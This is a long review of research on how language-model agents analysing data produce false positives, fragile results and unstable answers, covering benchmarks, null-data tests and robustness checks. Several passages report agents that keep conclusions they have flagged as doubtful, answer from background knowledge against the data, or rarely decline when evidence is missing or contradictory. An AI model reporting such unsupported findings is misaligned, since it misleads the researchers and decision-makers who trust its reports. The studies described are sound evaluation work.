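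The reported interval excluded zero in 11.1% of experiments on average, ranging from 9.6% to 12.5% across models. The rate was 7.5% when He and colleagues instead reported each model's first proposal, made before it had seen any results. It was 6.8% under a rule they call Lock Before Reveal, which fixes the analysis of each batch of data before its outcomes become visible. The models had the same instructions under this rule, including the remark about the product team, so the remark alone did not produce the higher rate.

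The first proposal involved no search, so its false positive rate should have been about 5%, not 7.5%. He and colleagues do not explain the difference, but chance is the most likely cause. A valid 5% test gives an average of 12 false positives in 240 experiments, while 7.5% corresponds to 18, and chance alone would produce 18 or more about 6% of the time. The rate is an average over eleven models, but they all appear to have analysed the same 240 random assignments. If so, averaging does little to reduce the effect of chance, because an unlucky assignment affects every model's result. In a separate check with 2,000 fresh assignments, Lock Before Reveal's intervals missed the true effect 5.0% to 5.1% of the time. That check used more databases and did not test the first proposals separately, so it supports chance as the explanation but does not prove it.

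The paper reports that searching doubled the false-positive rate compared with the theoretical 5%. Compared with the first proposals, which probably shared the same unlucky assignments, the rate rose by about half. The check with fresh assignments suggests a similar increase. He and colleagues always picked whichever of ten proposals gave the most misleading result, and the intervals missed the true effect in 7.5% to 8.0% of cases. Searching did increase the rate, but only by about three percentage points.

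### Why the two error rates differ

Opus 5.5's 34% and the 11.1% in the randomised experiments measure different things. The 34% comes from Liu, who counted the verdicts of agents that set their own standard of evidence. The 11.1% comes from He and colleagues, who counted how often a 95% interval excluded zero. Their models could influence the interval through the choice of variables, but they could not accept weak evidence or misread a p-value, because a program did the arithmetic and the threshold was fixed. Rewolinski and colleagues identified two failures on shuffled data, misreading p-values and following the most significant of several models, and only the second was possible in the randomised experiments.

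The models also had much less room to search than Liu's agents did. Each of Liu's eight predictors was a separate chance to find a pattern, and an agent could combine or transform them in any way. In the randomised experiments, all ten analyses compared the same treated people with the same control people, so their estimates were strongly correlated. The observed 11.1% is what two or three independent tests would give, whereas ten would give 40%.

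This suggests that an agent is less likely to report a false positive when it analyses a randomised experiment with a fixed outcome than when it searches openly for predictors. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models and tasks. He and colleagues also fixed everything except the adjustment variables. In practice, an agent analysing an experiment can often choose among several outcomes, drop participants or look for an effect in subgroups, and each choice adds chances of a false positive.

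### What null data can and cannot measure

Null data make it possible to tell whether a reported effect is wrong, which is usually not possible with real data. On two real series of investment returns, Opus 5.5 reported a predictable signal in all 20 of its runs. Liu could not tell whether the signal was real because only three months of later data were available. Opus 5.5's record on null data is a reason not to give much weight to the agreement among its runs.

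With real data, a model can also use information from its training. When Liu asked Opus 5.5 to recall one of the two series from memory, it gave values for only 28 of 120 months, but those values were almost exactly correct. Anonymous simulated data prevent this, but they also stop an agent from using subject knowledge that might help it dismiss an implausible predictor. The error rates could therefore be higher or lower on a file with meaningful column names.

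False-positive rates do not transfer well from one setting to another. In Liu's tests, they varied nearly threefold between models given the same datasets, and a single sentence nearly quadrupled the rate for Sol. Liu's simulated markets were also tidy, with at most one useful predictor, a relationship that usually stayed constant, and no missing values or coding errors. Estimating how often an agent will err on hospital records would require testing it on null data that resemble them.

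Few agents run such a test unprompted. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended scientific discovery, scored four coding agents on how well they tested their own findings. This included checking whether the same analysis would report an effect in data with no signal. The agents earned 11% to 16% of the available marks for testing their findings, compared with 78% to 81% for keeping a traceable record of their work.

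Liu's simulations and the randomised experiments also leave out confounding, such as poverty, which can make large classes look harmful. An apparent effect in these null datasets can only come from chance or from an accident of construction, like the repeated returns. An agent that never produced a false positive on simulated noise could still mistake a confounded association for an effect, and a stricter significance threshold would not remove that error.

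## Tests with answer keys: wrong methods and results that rest on a few data points

To test how an agent handles the outliers, repeated measurements and missing values in a real file, researchers analyse a real dataset themselves, hide the result and use it as an *answer key* for the agent's work. Tests on null data reveal little about this. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a collection of 425 tasks with answer keys from economics, biology and medicine.

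Each task gives the agent a hypothesis, a description of the variables and a data file, but no statistical method. The agent writes code in the statistical language R, reports a p-value and decides whether the result is significant at the 5% level. In one task, based on a randomised trial among older people living alone in India, the agent must test whether therapy by phone reduced depression three weeks later. The file holds 3,009 measurements of 1,113 people. The reference analysis accounts for the repeated measurements and gives a p-value of 0.876.

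The answer keys come from logged runs of code, not from numbers copied from papers. For economics, Miao and colleagues ran the scripts the original researchers deposited. For biology, they rewrote the analysis from each paper's methods section, and for medicine, they used course notes from Vanderbilt University. They dropped any analysis they could not reproduce, and reviewers trained in statistics checked every remaining question, dataset and key against its source.

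Some tasks contain traps that make a simple method misleading. One trap is clustered observations. For example, if a study measures 1,000 people three times each, and two measurements of the same person correlate at 0.5, a test that compares treated with untreated people as if all 3,000 measurements came from different people understates the standard error by a factor of 1.41. This raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 17%. Unequal variance can also raise the false-positive rate. If a group of 20 has three times the standard deviation of a group of 80, a t-test that assumes equal variance gives a false positive roughly a quarter of the time. The other main trap is outliers.

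### Accuracy on easy and hard tasks

Miao and colleagues classed 222 tasks as hard, either because the reference method needs careful specification, as regressions for survival times do, or because they had deliberately added a flaw to the data. They gave each answer a lenient score, which requires only the right decision about significance, and a strict score, which also requires a p-value close to the key's. To measure closeness, they converted each p-value to a z-score, the distance from zero in standard errors that would produce it, and allowed a difference of 0.5. If the key's p-value is 0.03, the agent must report one between about 0.008 and 0.05.

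| Model | Easy, lenient | Easy, strict | Hard, lenient | Hard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 46% | 58% | 27% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 77% | 45% | 60% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71% | 54% | 47% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 26% | 37% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 79% | 41% | 52% | 24% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |

A coin flip would make the right decision half the time, so GPT-5.4's 58% on the hard tasks is poor. Scores below 50% probably reflect runs that ended without a readable answer, which counted as wrong. For example, GPT-OSS-120B made the right decision in 48% of single runs on easy tasks, but it got 86% of those tasks right in at least one of three runs.

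The strict score exaggerates the problem somewhat. For example, an agent fails if it reports a p-value of 0.000001 when the key has 0.0001, because the z-scores differ by 1.0, even though both values are strong evidence against the null hypothesis. The lenient score does not separate false positives from missed effects, so GPT-5.4's 42% error rate on hard tasks is not comparable with the false-positive rates that Liu measured on simulated returns.

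Models released after GPT-5.4 (March 2026) still have this difficulty. In *SleuthBench* (2026), six models from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families used Python to answer questions about data tables. They got 84% of the questions about data quality right, but only 42% of those about how much individual variables contribute. On these contribution questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 45% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72%.

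### How one point can create a correlation

One P-Bench task is to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its *purity*, the share of cells in the sample that are cancerous. A few tumours have extreme values. GPT-5.4 identified them but still fitted a straight line to all the data and reported a highly significant association. A rank-based test, the reference method for this task, shows no significant association. Opus 5.5 also kept its conclusion in Liu's experiment despite recognising a problem with it.

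For example, suppose nine tumours have 1, 2 or 3 mutations per million DNA letters and a purity of 10%, 20% or 30%, with one tumour for each combination. The correlation between mutation rate and purity is zero. Adding a tenth tumour with 10 mutations per million letters and a purity of 100% raises the correlation to 0.91, with a p-value of 0.0003.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, so the tenth tumour counts only as the highest on both measures, however far it lies from the rest. The rank correlation is 0.29, with a p-value of 0.41.

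Larger files give less protection than one might expect. If n points have no correlation, and one more point lies a standard deviations above the average on both variables, the correlation becomes:

a² / (a² + n + 1)

If two variables are unrelated across 100 points, adding one point that is five standard deviations from the mean on both gives a correlation of 0.20 and a p-value of 0.047. This effect is fragile because deleting that one row removes it.

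The rank-based test is not always the better choice. If the tenth tumour is a recording error, it should not affect the answer at all. If it is genuine, it is the only evidence about heavily mutated tumours, and ranking discards most of that evidence. An analyst who cannot tell can report the result both with and without the extreme points. P-Bench answers are a single p-value, so reporting both results earns no credit.

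### Training an agent to get the p-value right

Miao and colleagues also tried to train small models to have better statistical judgement. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B, and called the resulting agents Fisher-R1. Real analyses with verified answers are scarce, so they used 8,642 synthetic tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted simulation scripts for 27 statistical methods, and the researchers varied the sample size and set the effect to zero, borderline or medium. Each script generated a dataset and analysed it with the method the script was written for, and the resulting p-value became the answer key.

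Training had two stages. The models first learned to imitate 3,851 analyses in which Sonnet 4.6 had reached the right decision. They then practised by reinforcement learning, attempting each task eight times, with training making the better-scoring attempts more likely. A tenth of the score depended on the decision and the rest on the p-value. With z for the agent's z-score and z* for the key's, both capped at 5, the p-value part was:

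exp(-|z - z*|)

If the answer key's p-value is 0.5, an agent that reports 0.4 scores 0.85 out of 1 on this part, and one that reports 0.001 scores 0.07. Miao and colleagues gave no marks for the choice of method, because several methods may be defensible. They expected an agent that used an unsuitable method to lose marks because its p-value would differ from the key's.

On hard tasks, the 14B model's lenient score rose from 52% to 66%, above GPT-5.4's 58%. On easy tasks, GPT-5.4 stayed ahead, at 93% against 87%. Their strict scores were within three points of each other on both sets. This is a large gain for a model that can run on a hospital's own computers, but much of it came from completing more runs. When Miao and colleagues compared one run per task before and after training for the 7B model, runs that failed for operational reasons fell from 185 to 36, while wrong choices of method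 fell only from 50 to 29. Under strict scoring, the trained model still failed 77% of the tasks with an added data flaw. It did improve on tasks that, like the tumour example, call for Spearman's correlation, with successes rising from 7 to 42 out of 55.

Neither the benchmark nor the training covers correction for multiple comparisons. Every P-Bench task states one hypothesis in advance, so an agent could score perfectly and still run 25 uncorrected tests when a user asks for interesting patterns. The answer keys for the synthetic datasets record what the right method found in each sample, not whether the simulated effect was real. When a dataset simulated with no effect gives a significant result by chance, the training rewards the agent for reporting it.

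### Is the weak point execution or the choice of method?

Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the method. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced. The agents received the data, a description of the methods, and the results tables with every number removed, and had to write the code and fill in the tables. The three best agents matched the published sign for 85% to 91% of the coefficients they produced. The best one, GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, also came within 1.96 standard errors of the published coefficient more than 80% of the time.

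Matching the sign is an easy test, since always guessing "positive" would succeed 68% of the time. The best agent also left out about 14% of the coefficients, and counting those as failures would lower its score from 91% to roughly 78%. Scores also depended on the program around the model, and GPT-5.4 matched only 75% of signs in a simpler one. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the work on 20 papers with two of the agents, 25% to 32% of the paired coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

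Many of the remaining errors also came from choices the agents made where the paper did not specify what to do. One paper did not explain how its data coded political parties, and Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats when the correct code was 200. The program ran normally but produced a table about the wrong party. A language model that traced the errors attributed the largest share to gaps or mistakes in the papers' descriptions, and a smaller share to the agents. These shares are rough, because human checkers confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they reviewed.

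*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested a language model on 174 causal questions. For each one, the model had to specify a research design before estimating the effect. In 81% of cases it named the right general strategy, such as comparing changes over time between a treated and an untreated group, but it got every part of the design right in only 38%. A fully correct design had to include the necessary control variables and exclude any that the treatment could have changed, because controlling for those can hide a real effect or create a false one.

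The most direct comparison is in *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models read about a real study, committed to a design, and then wrote code to carry it out on simulated data with the same structure. They recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases, and in 51.5% when the reference design replaced their own. Choosing the design was therefore a major obstacle, but nearly half the attempts failed even with the reference design.

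That remaining half probably overstates how often a full agent would fail. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues had models write their code in a single attempt, but an agent can read an error message and try again. Some failures gave no error message, though. Of the 426 programs in that test that ran without an error message, 40 returned an estimate more than 50% away from the reference, and another 26 returned no usable estimate. On one earlier task, models from two companies produced the same wrong estimate of 5.075, against a reference value of 1.428, so comparing their answers would have seemed to confirm the wrong result.

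Agents' errors rarely come from arithmetic. When the trained 7B model failed, the errors lay in its choice of sample, statistical model or method for computing the standard error. Miao and colleagues found no case where the p-value was wrong once these were fixed.

### False conclusions from machine-labelled text

Errors can also enter before the statistical analysis begins. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text, such as marking each sentence in a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether the labels differ between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such tests lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 published labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts per task, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, with human labels as the answer key. They counted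 a conclusion as wrong if only one set of labels, machine or human, gave a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, reported a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed, and reported another 4% in the wrong direction. Baumann and colleagues weighted the two kinds of case equally, so the overall error rate was 31%. The smallest models were wrong about half the time.

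Random labels produced false positives in only 8% of cases, far less often than GPT-4o did. Random mistakes are equally common in both groups and make any difference between them harder to detect, but a language model's mistakes can differ between the groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the same point about medical records, where a model must be equally good at spotting side effects in treated and untreated patients.

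Suppose 30% of the sentences in both Conservative and Labour manifestos are right-wing. A model correctly labels 90% of the right-wing sentences from Conservatives but only 80% of those from Labour, and it wrongly labels 5% of each party's other sentences as right-wing. It will therefore label 30.5% of Conservative sentences and 27.5% of Labour ones as right-wing. This gap of 3 percentage points has a p-value of 0.14 with 1,000 sentences per party and about 0.001 with 5,000, so more data makes this false positive more likely.

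An analyst can also search for a significant result by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. An agent that labels the text and runs the regression could make choices at both steps in one run, and its report might not mention them.

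These rates depend on treating the human labels as correct. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, but many of their datasets had only one labeller per text. They also acknowledge that the human-labelled results are estimates. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and machine labels give 0.04, the machine result counts as a false positive, although the evidence is nearly the same. The false positive rate was highest in such borderline cases, at close to 70%.

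More recently, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question whether human labels should serve as the answer key. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, they had three doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label texts from 14 political science studies. On the clearer half of the tasks, agreement among the students was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the students and each model except the oldest was 0.47 to 0.64. On the other half, agreement among the students was only 0.28. A second team of human labellers would presumably also have overturned some of the conclusions in Baumann and colleagues' key.

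This doesn't show that regressions using the newer models' labels are reliable, because Nakamura and colleagues compared only the labels. A model can agree with humans as often as humans agree with each other and still make more mistakes about one party than the other. Making the labelling rules clearer for one task raised agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

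### What a key can establish when several analyses are defensible

An answer key is most informative when the agent's method is wrong according to statistical theory. For example, treating three measurements of one person as three people understates the uncertainty, whatever the research question, so a mismatch with the key reveals a real error. When several methods are valid, a mismatch shows only that the agent and the key's author chose different ones.

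In one of Fisher-R1's training tasks, the agent has to determine whether two groups of web servers differ in response time. Some of the response times are very long, and the answer key uses a rank-based test, which gives a p-value of 0.018. Miao and colleagues count a t-test, which gives a p-value of 0.07, as the wrong analysis. But the t-test compares average times, which matter to a company that pays for server time by the second, and with 200 requests it may well be reliable enough. Both tests can be correct because they estimate different quantities. An agent trained on such keys learns their writers' conventions as well as sound statistics.

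Zhang and colleagues describe their key as a reference path, not the only correct analysis. They also found a sign that its conventions favour some models. Language-model agents drafted the reference designs, and on the two newest pairs of studies and simulated datasets, supplying the reference design helped only models from the same family as those agents. A better key would accept the range of results from defensible analyses, but someone would first have to decide which analyses are defensible.

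A key taken from a published paper can also be wrong because the paper's finding is a false positive. P-Bench's reviewers checked that each key matched its source, and Kohler and colleagues chose papers whose numbers others had reproduced, but neither check shows that the effect exists. If it doesn't, an agent that repeats the published finding gets full marks, while one that finds the flaw and reports no effect is marked wrong.

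## Tests that change the input without changing the answer

A researcher without an answer key can still test an agent by changing the input in a way that should not affect the answer, then checking whether the answer changes. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label. If it does, at least one of the two labels is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

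Statisticians have a similar idea called the *stability principle*. A conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's choices. Yu and Kumbier (2019) applied this principle to the whole of an analysis in *Veridical Data Science*. An ordinary confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from drawing a different sample, but the uncertainty from the analyst's choices can be just as large. In *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, Rewolinski and Yu (2025) had graduate students clean the same medical dataset with guidance from a clinician. The students treated missing and inconsistent values so differently that the resulting models' predictive performance varied about as much as it did when the researchers resampled the patients.

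### The Yes check and the Overlap check

Rewolinski and colleagues used this principle to build two checks for agents that answer yes-or-no questions with a score from 0 to 100. They made five changes to the input that should not alter a competent analyst's answer: adding irrelevant columns, anonymising the column names, swapping those names, and opening the question with a stated strong belief in "Yes" or in "No".

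The agent analysed the data 20 times under each change, giving 100 scores. The researchers then repeated all 100 runs after shuffling every column separately, so that a "Yes" answer was no longer justified.

The *Yes check* tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. It uses the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 100 scores at random from the 100 real ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. The computer does this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are 50 or lower, and the check passes if that share is below 0.05.

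Suppose an agent runs only five times and scores 70, 70, 70, 70 and 30, for an average of 62. Five scores drawn at random from these, with replacement, will average 50 or less if at least three of them are 30. This happens 5.8% of the time, so the check narrowly fails. With ten runs, eight scoring 70 and two scoring 30, a random draw of ten scores averages 50 or less 3.3% of the time, so the check passes.

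The *Overlap check* tests whether the agent responds differently to real data and to noise. If f(x) is the smoothed distribution of scores on the real data and g(x) the distribution on the shuffled data, the overlap is:

OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of scores are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. Sorting the scores into low, middle and high bands gives a rough estimate. Suppose 10% of the real runs score low, 30% middle and 60% high, and the shuffled runs split 70%, 25% and 5%. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each band, 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.40. Half the overlap is the error rate of the best guess about whether a single score came from real or shuffled data, which here is 20%. Rewolinski and colleagues set the limit at an overlap of 0.2, or one wrong guess in ten.

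Together, the checks have four possible outcomes:

| | Overlap below 0.2 | Overlap of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliably above 50 | A stable "Yes" | A "Yes" that may not rest on the data |
| Average not reliably above 50 | Some positive signal, but too little for a "Yes" | No evidence for a "Yes" |

The description in the lower left is correct only if the real data score higher than the shuffled data. If the true relationship is the opposite of the one the question asks about, an agent might score the real data around 5 and the shuffled data around 30. The overlap would then be low even though there is no positive signal.

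### Results on simulated and real data

Rewolinski and colleagues first planted signals of known strength to see whether the checks respond to real effects. They fitted a linear regression to each of eleven datasets from BLADE, a benchmark based on published research questions. They then replaced the outcome with the regression's predictions plus random noise. For a signal that explains 1% of the variation in the outcome, the noise must have 99 times the variance of the predictions.

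With no signal, all eleven datasets correctly failed both checks, but eleven are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 24%. As the signal grew to 1% and then 10%, scores generally rose and the overlap fell. In two datasets the scores fell because the planted signal was in the opposite direction to the one in the question.

The next test used the real outcomes. GPT-5.2-Codex analysed each dataset 200 times, half of them on shuffled data.

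| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking lecturers get different student ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do modern humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 | 27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | Both |
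| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do smaller classes go with better results? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between capuchin monkeys? | 30 | 25 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | Neither |
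| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with age and culture? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and the Californian schools dataset, used for a question about class size, passed only the Yes check. For every dataset, the agent answered "Yes" in at least one run, so a user who ran it once could have received a "Yes" even to the hurricane question, where the average was a clear "No".

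An ambiguous question may explain the schools result, which Rewolinski and colleagues describe as an analysis failure in which the agent's "Yes" may not be grounded in the data. Scores for real and shuffled data can overlap heavily because the agent says "Yes" to noise or because it says "No" to real data. On the shuffled schools data the average score was only 17, so the agent was not finding effects in noise. Its scores on the real data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20, and the low ones overlapped with the scores for noise. The question does not specify whether to adjust for differences in income between districts, so different runs may have answered different questions. A single "Yes" is unreliable under either explanation, but if ambiguity is the cause, the remedy would be to make the question more precise rather than to use a more careful agent.

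Whether a dataset passes also depends on the limit the user sets. The mortgage and schools datasets had nearly the same average score, but with a limit of 0.2, the mortgage dataset passed with an overlap of 0.102 and the schools dataset failed with 0.280. Both would fail with a limit of 0.1, and both would pass with a limit of 0.3.

Users can also choose a different comparison. A school deciding whether to hire teachers needs to know whether the effect is large enough to justify the cost, not just whether it exists. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore replaced the shuffled data with data containing a signal that explains 1% of the variation. The football and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks, because the agent tended to answer "Yes" to the 1% signal as well. Even an effect that small can be statistically significant in a large dataset.

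### High scores on shuffled data

Rewolinski and colleagues attribute the vast majority of "Yes" answers to shuffled data to misread p-values and reliance on the most significant analysis. They do not report how many runs made each error.

In one run on the shuffled tooth data, the agent misread its p-values. It compared humans with three other primate groups and got p-values of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.68. Humans had lost 5.4% of their teeth and chimpanzees had lost 6.5%. The agent still wrote that humans tend to lose more teeth, and scored the answer 60.

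The run that scored 70 on shuffled data about children at eight sites relied on its most significant results. It fitted two models, each comparing seven of the sites with the eighth, for 14 comparisons in all. The smallest p-value was about 0.006, which a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests raises to 0.08. The agent reported that several sites differed significantly, but all seven comparisons in a model share the eighth site. If that site is unusual by chance, several comparisons will be significant at once. A single test of whether the sites differ at all would have avoided this problem.

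### How many runs the checks need

Doing a hundred runs on real data and a hundred on shuffled data takes a lot of computing for one question. For eight of the eleven datasets, five to ten runs nearly always gave the same classification as the full hundred. The football dataset needed about 15. For the schools dataset, samples of fewer than about 50 runs gave the final classification less than half the time, and the mortgage dataset's classification did not become stable until about 100 runs.

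Even that is optimistic, because the subsamples came from the same hundred runs that supplied the final classification. Another hundred runs might give the mortgage dataset a different classification. Its average was 53.5, with a p-value of 0.023, but 50 runs with the same average and spread would give a p-value of about 0.07 and fail the Yes check. The check measures how precisely the user knows the agent's average answer, so with enough runs even an average of 51 would pass. Very few runs can also pass too easily. If an agent runs three times and scores above 50 each time, every bootstrap average is also above 50, and the p-value is close to zero.

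The five harmless changes seem to have caused little of this variation. In each dataset, the type of change explained less than 6% of the variance in scores, and dividing 100 scores into five groups at random would explain about 4% on average. The two leading statements push in opposite directions, so a strong effect of either would have made the groups differ. The runs seem to have differed mainly because the agent makes different choices each time. Liu, by contrast, found that a sentence about prior research changed many verdicts, though that sentence claimed evidence and the leading statements here expressed only a belief.

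It may be reasonable for an agent to change its answer when the user states a belief. Suppose the data are twice as likely if an effect exists as if it does not. Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of the effect at 67%, while someone who began at 20% should put it at 33%, so they can reasonably reach opposite verdicts from the same analysis. But the agent has no reason to report a different estimate or p-value because of what the user believes, so a test would be more informative if it compared those numbers as well as the final score.

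### Effects that pass both checks without being real

A chance pattern can pass both checks, because all the runs on real data use the same sample. An agent asked whether education and leisure are related in Kucharski's file of random numbers would probably find the same correlation in nearly every run, and find none after shuffling. More runs would not show whether the correlation would appear in a new sample.

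Confounded findings can also pass these checks. An agent that never adjusts for district income may report in every run that large classes lower scores. Shuffling removes this and every other association, so the overlap with findings from the shuffled data will be low. The checks can expose an agent that is guessing or reacting to noise, but they cannot distinguish a causal effect from a stable non-causal association.

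Shuffling each column separately also makes the noise easier to recognise than it would be in practice, because it removes the relationships among the control variables as well as those with the outcome. Real data with no effect of interest usually still contain many other relationships. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest testing more realistic alternatives, and note that the BLADE datasets come from published studies that the model may have seen in training.

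### Harmless and harmful changes to spreadsheets

In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes on newer models. They took questions with known answers about spreadsheets and other data files, and used language models to produce 2,340 altered versions. Twelve kinds of change, such as reordering rows, converting units or splitting one table into several, left the correct answer intact. Seven others removed or contradicted evidence that the question needed, so the right response was to decline or ask for clarification. Ten experts reviewed the altered tasks and kept about 86% of them. Eight models then worked on the tasks with Python and command-line tools.

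| Model | Correct answers lost after a harmless change | Score for declining when evidence was missing or contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.0% | 7.5% |

The middle column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Its rate includes some failures that would have happened without the change, because a model that answers correctly once may fail when given the same file again. The differences between kinds of change are more informative. Reordering rows or columns, or replacing a heading with a synonym, made relatively few answers wrong. The most damaging change for every model was adding rows labelled in the table as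 something other than observations, such as totals or simulated records.

Suppose a file lists four shops that each sold 10 items, then a row labelled "Total" with 40. An agent that averages the whole column gets 16. An experienced analyst would remove the total, so the correct answer is still 10, but the agent must notice the label. This tests careful reading more than sensitivity to irrelevant details. For several kinds of change, including this one, the researchers kept only versions in which a plausible misreading would give a different answer, so the rates do not estimate how often agents fail on ordinary files.

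The models did far worse when the evidence was no longer there. Each response earned a full point for declining to answer and giving the right reason, and half a point for noticing the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 24.21%, but did not validly flag a problem in about two-thirds of cases. An instruction warning models about such faults raised the scores, but they remained low.

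Agents were better at noticing missing evidence than contradictory evidence, with average scores of 16.5% and 0.5%. A missing column often makes code fail, which alerts the agent. But if a file gives two different revenues for the same shop and month, or two columns have the same heading, the code may run normally and return a number. Shi and colleagues concluded that once a model finds an analysis that runs, it tends to continue without checking whether the data support it. An agent that does this with a contradictory file can report an effect that depends entirely on which of two records it happened to use.

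### Layout and column names

Models that read a table as text and answer without writing code are much more sensitive to layout. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) had seven models classify 3,481 rows from ten datasets. One task was to predict whether a person would donate blood. Three were general language models, including GPT-6 Luna. The other four were *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

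Rewriting a row as a list, as sentences or in another format changed 12% to 21% of each model's classifications. Reordering the columns changed 15% to 23%. For the models with public weights, changing the format altered answers about ten times as often as sending the identical request again. About a third or more of each model's classifications changed under at least one rewrite of the table.

Much of this did not show up in average performance. For some models, the average moved by less than one point, because the answers changed mostly on borderline rows, where the old answer was wrong about as often as the new one. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would miss the problem, although it matters to a person whose loan application is in one of those rows.

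Older models had the same weakness when predicting numbers. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten examples from a simple simulated relationship and asked it to predict new values. Renaming the variables from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable" changed the average prediction error by up to 82%.

These results do not carry over directly to data-analysis agents, and Liu and colleagues excluded models that write code. When a model predicts from text, the names and positions are part of the input to its calculation. An agent that writes code instead leaves the calculation to a regression function, which gives the same coefficients whatever the order of the rows or the names of the columns. Layout can then affect the result only through the code the agent writes, which is consistent with the small effect of row and column order in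 the spreadsheet tests. This no longer holds if the agent reads values off the screen or labels text itself before the statistical analysis.

The names of columns and categories can influence an agent's choices. In an experiment with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) replaced these names with codes before the model wrote programs to predict an outcome. Error rose by an average of only 1.1 percentage points over eight datasets. It rose by 3.3 points on predictions of whether water was safe to drink and fell by 2.2 points on a dataset about colleges. Some increase in error is reasonable, because the codes removed information that a human analyst would also use.

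### Stable answers that do not come from the data

Background knowledge becomes a problem when an agent uses it instead of the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested for this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. The agents ran code and included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Reordering the cells and genes and renaming identifiers had no measurable effect. The three Claude models gave the same answer 98% of the time, the same rate as when they received the original file twice.

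The agents' answers were almost perfectly stable under harmless changes to the input. But the Claude models answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data, compared with 95% with it. When the researchers edited the files so that the data supported a different option, only 61% of runs switched to that option, and 30% kept the original answer. In one case, they deleted the gene that was the correct answer. Opus 5.5 found that the gene was not in the file but still chose it, as the only option left.

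In most of the runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict between the file and well-established knowledge, though such a conflict might make a biologist distrust the file too. Agents changed their answer to match the edited data only slightly more often, in 67% of runs, when the edit looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types. The multiple-choice format probably made agents more likely to keep the original answer after a deletion, since they could rule out the other options. When "the provided data are insufficient" was offered as an option, the Claude models chose the original answer less than half as often after the evidence was deleted.

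Hiding the gene names had a larger effect. When Zhang and Li replaced every name with a code in the ten questions about individual genes, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%, which means the agents could already analyse the data. Accuracy on the unedited files barely changed, so here the names mostly let the agents answer without using the evidence.

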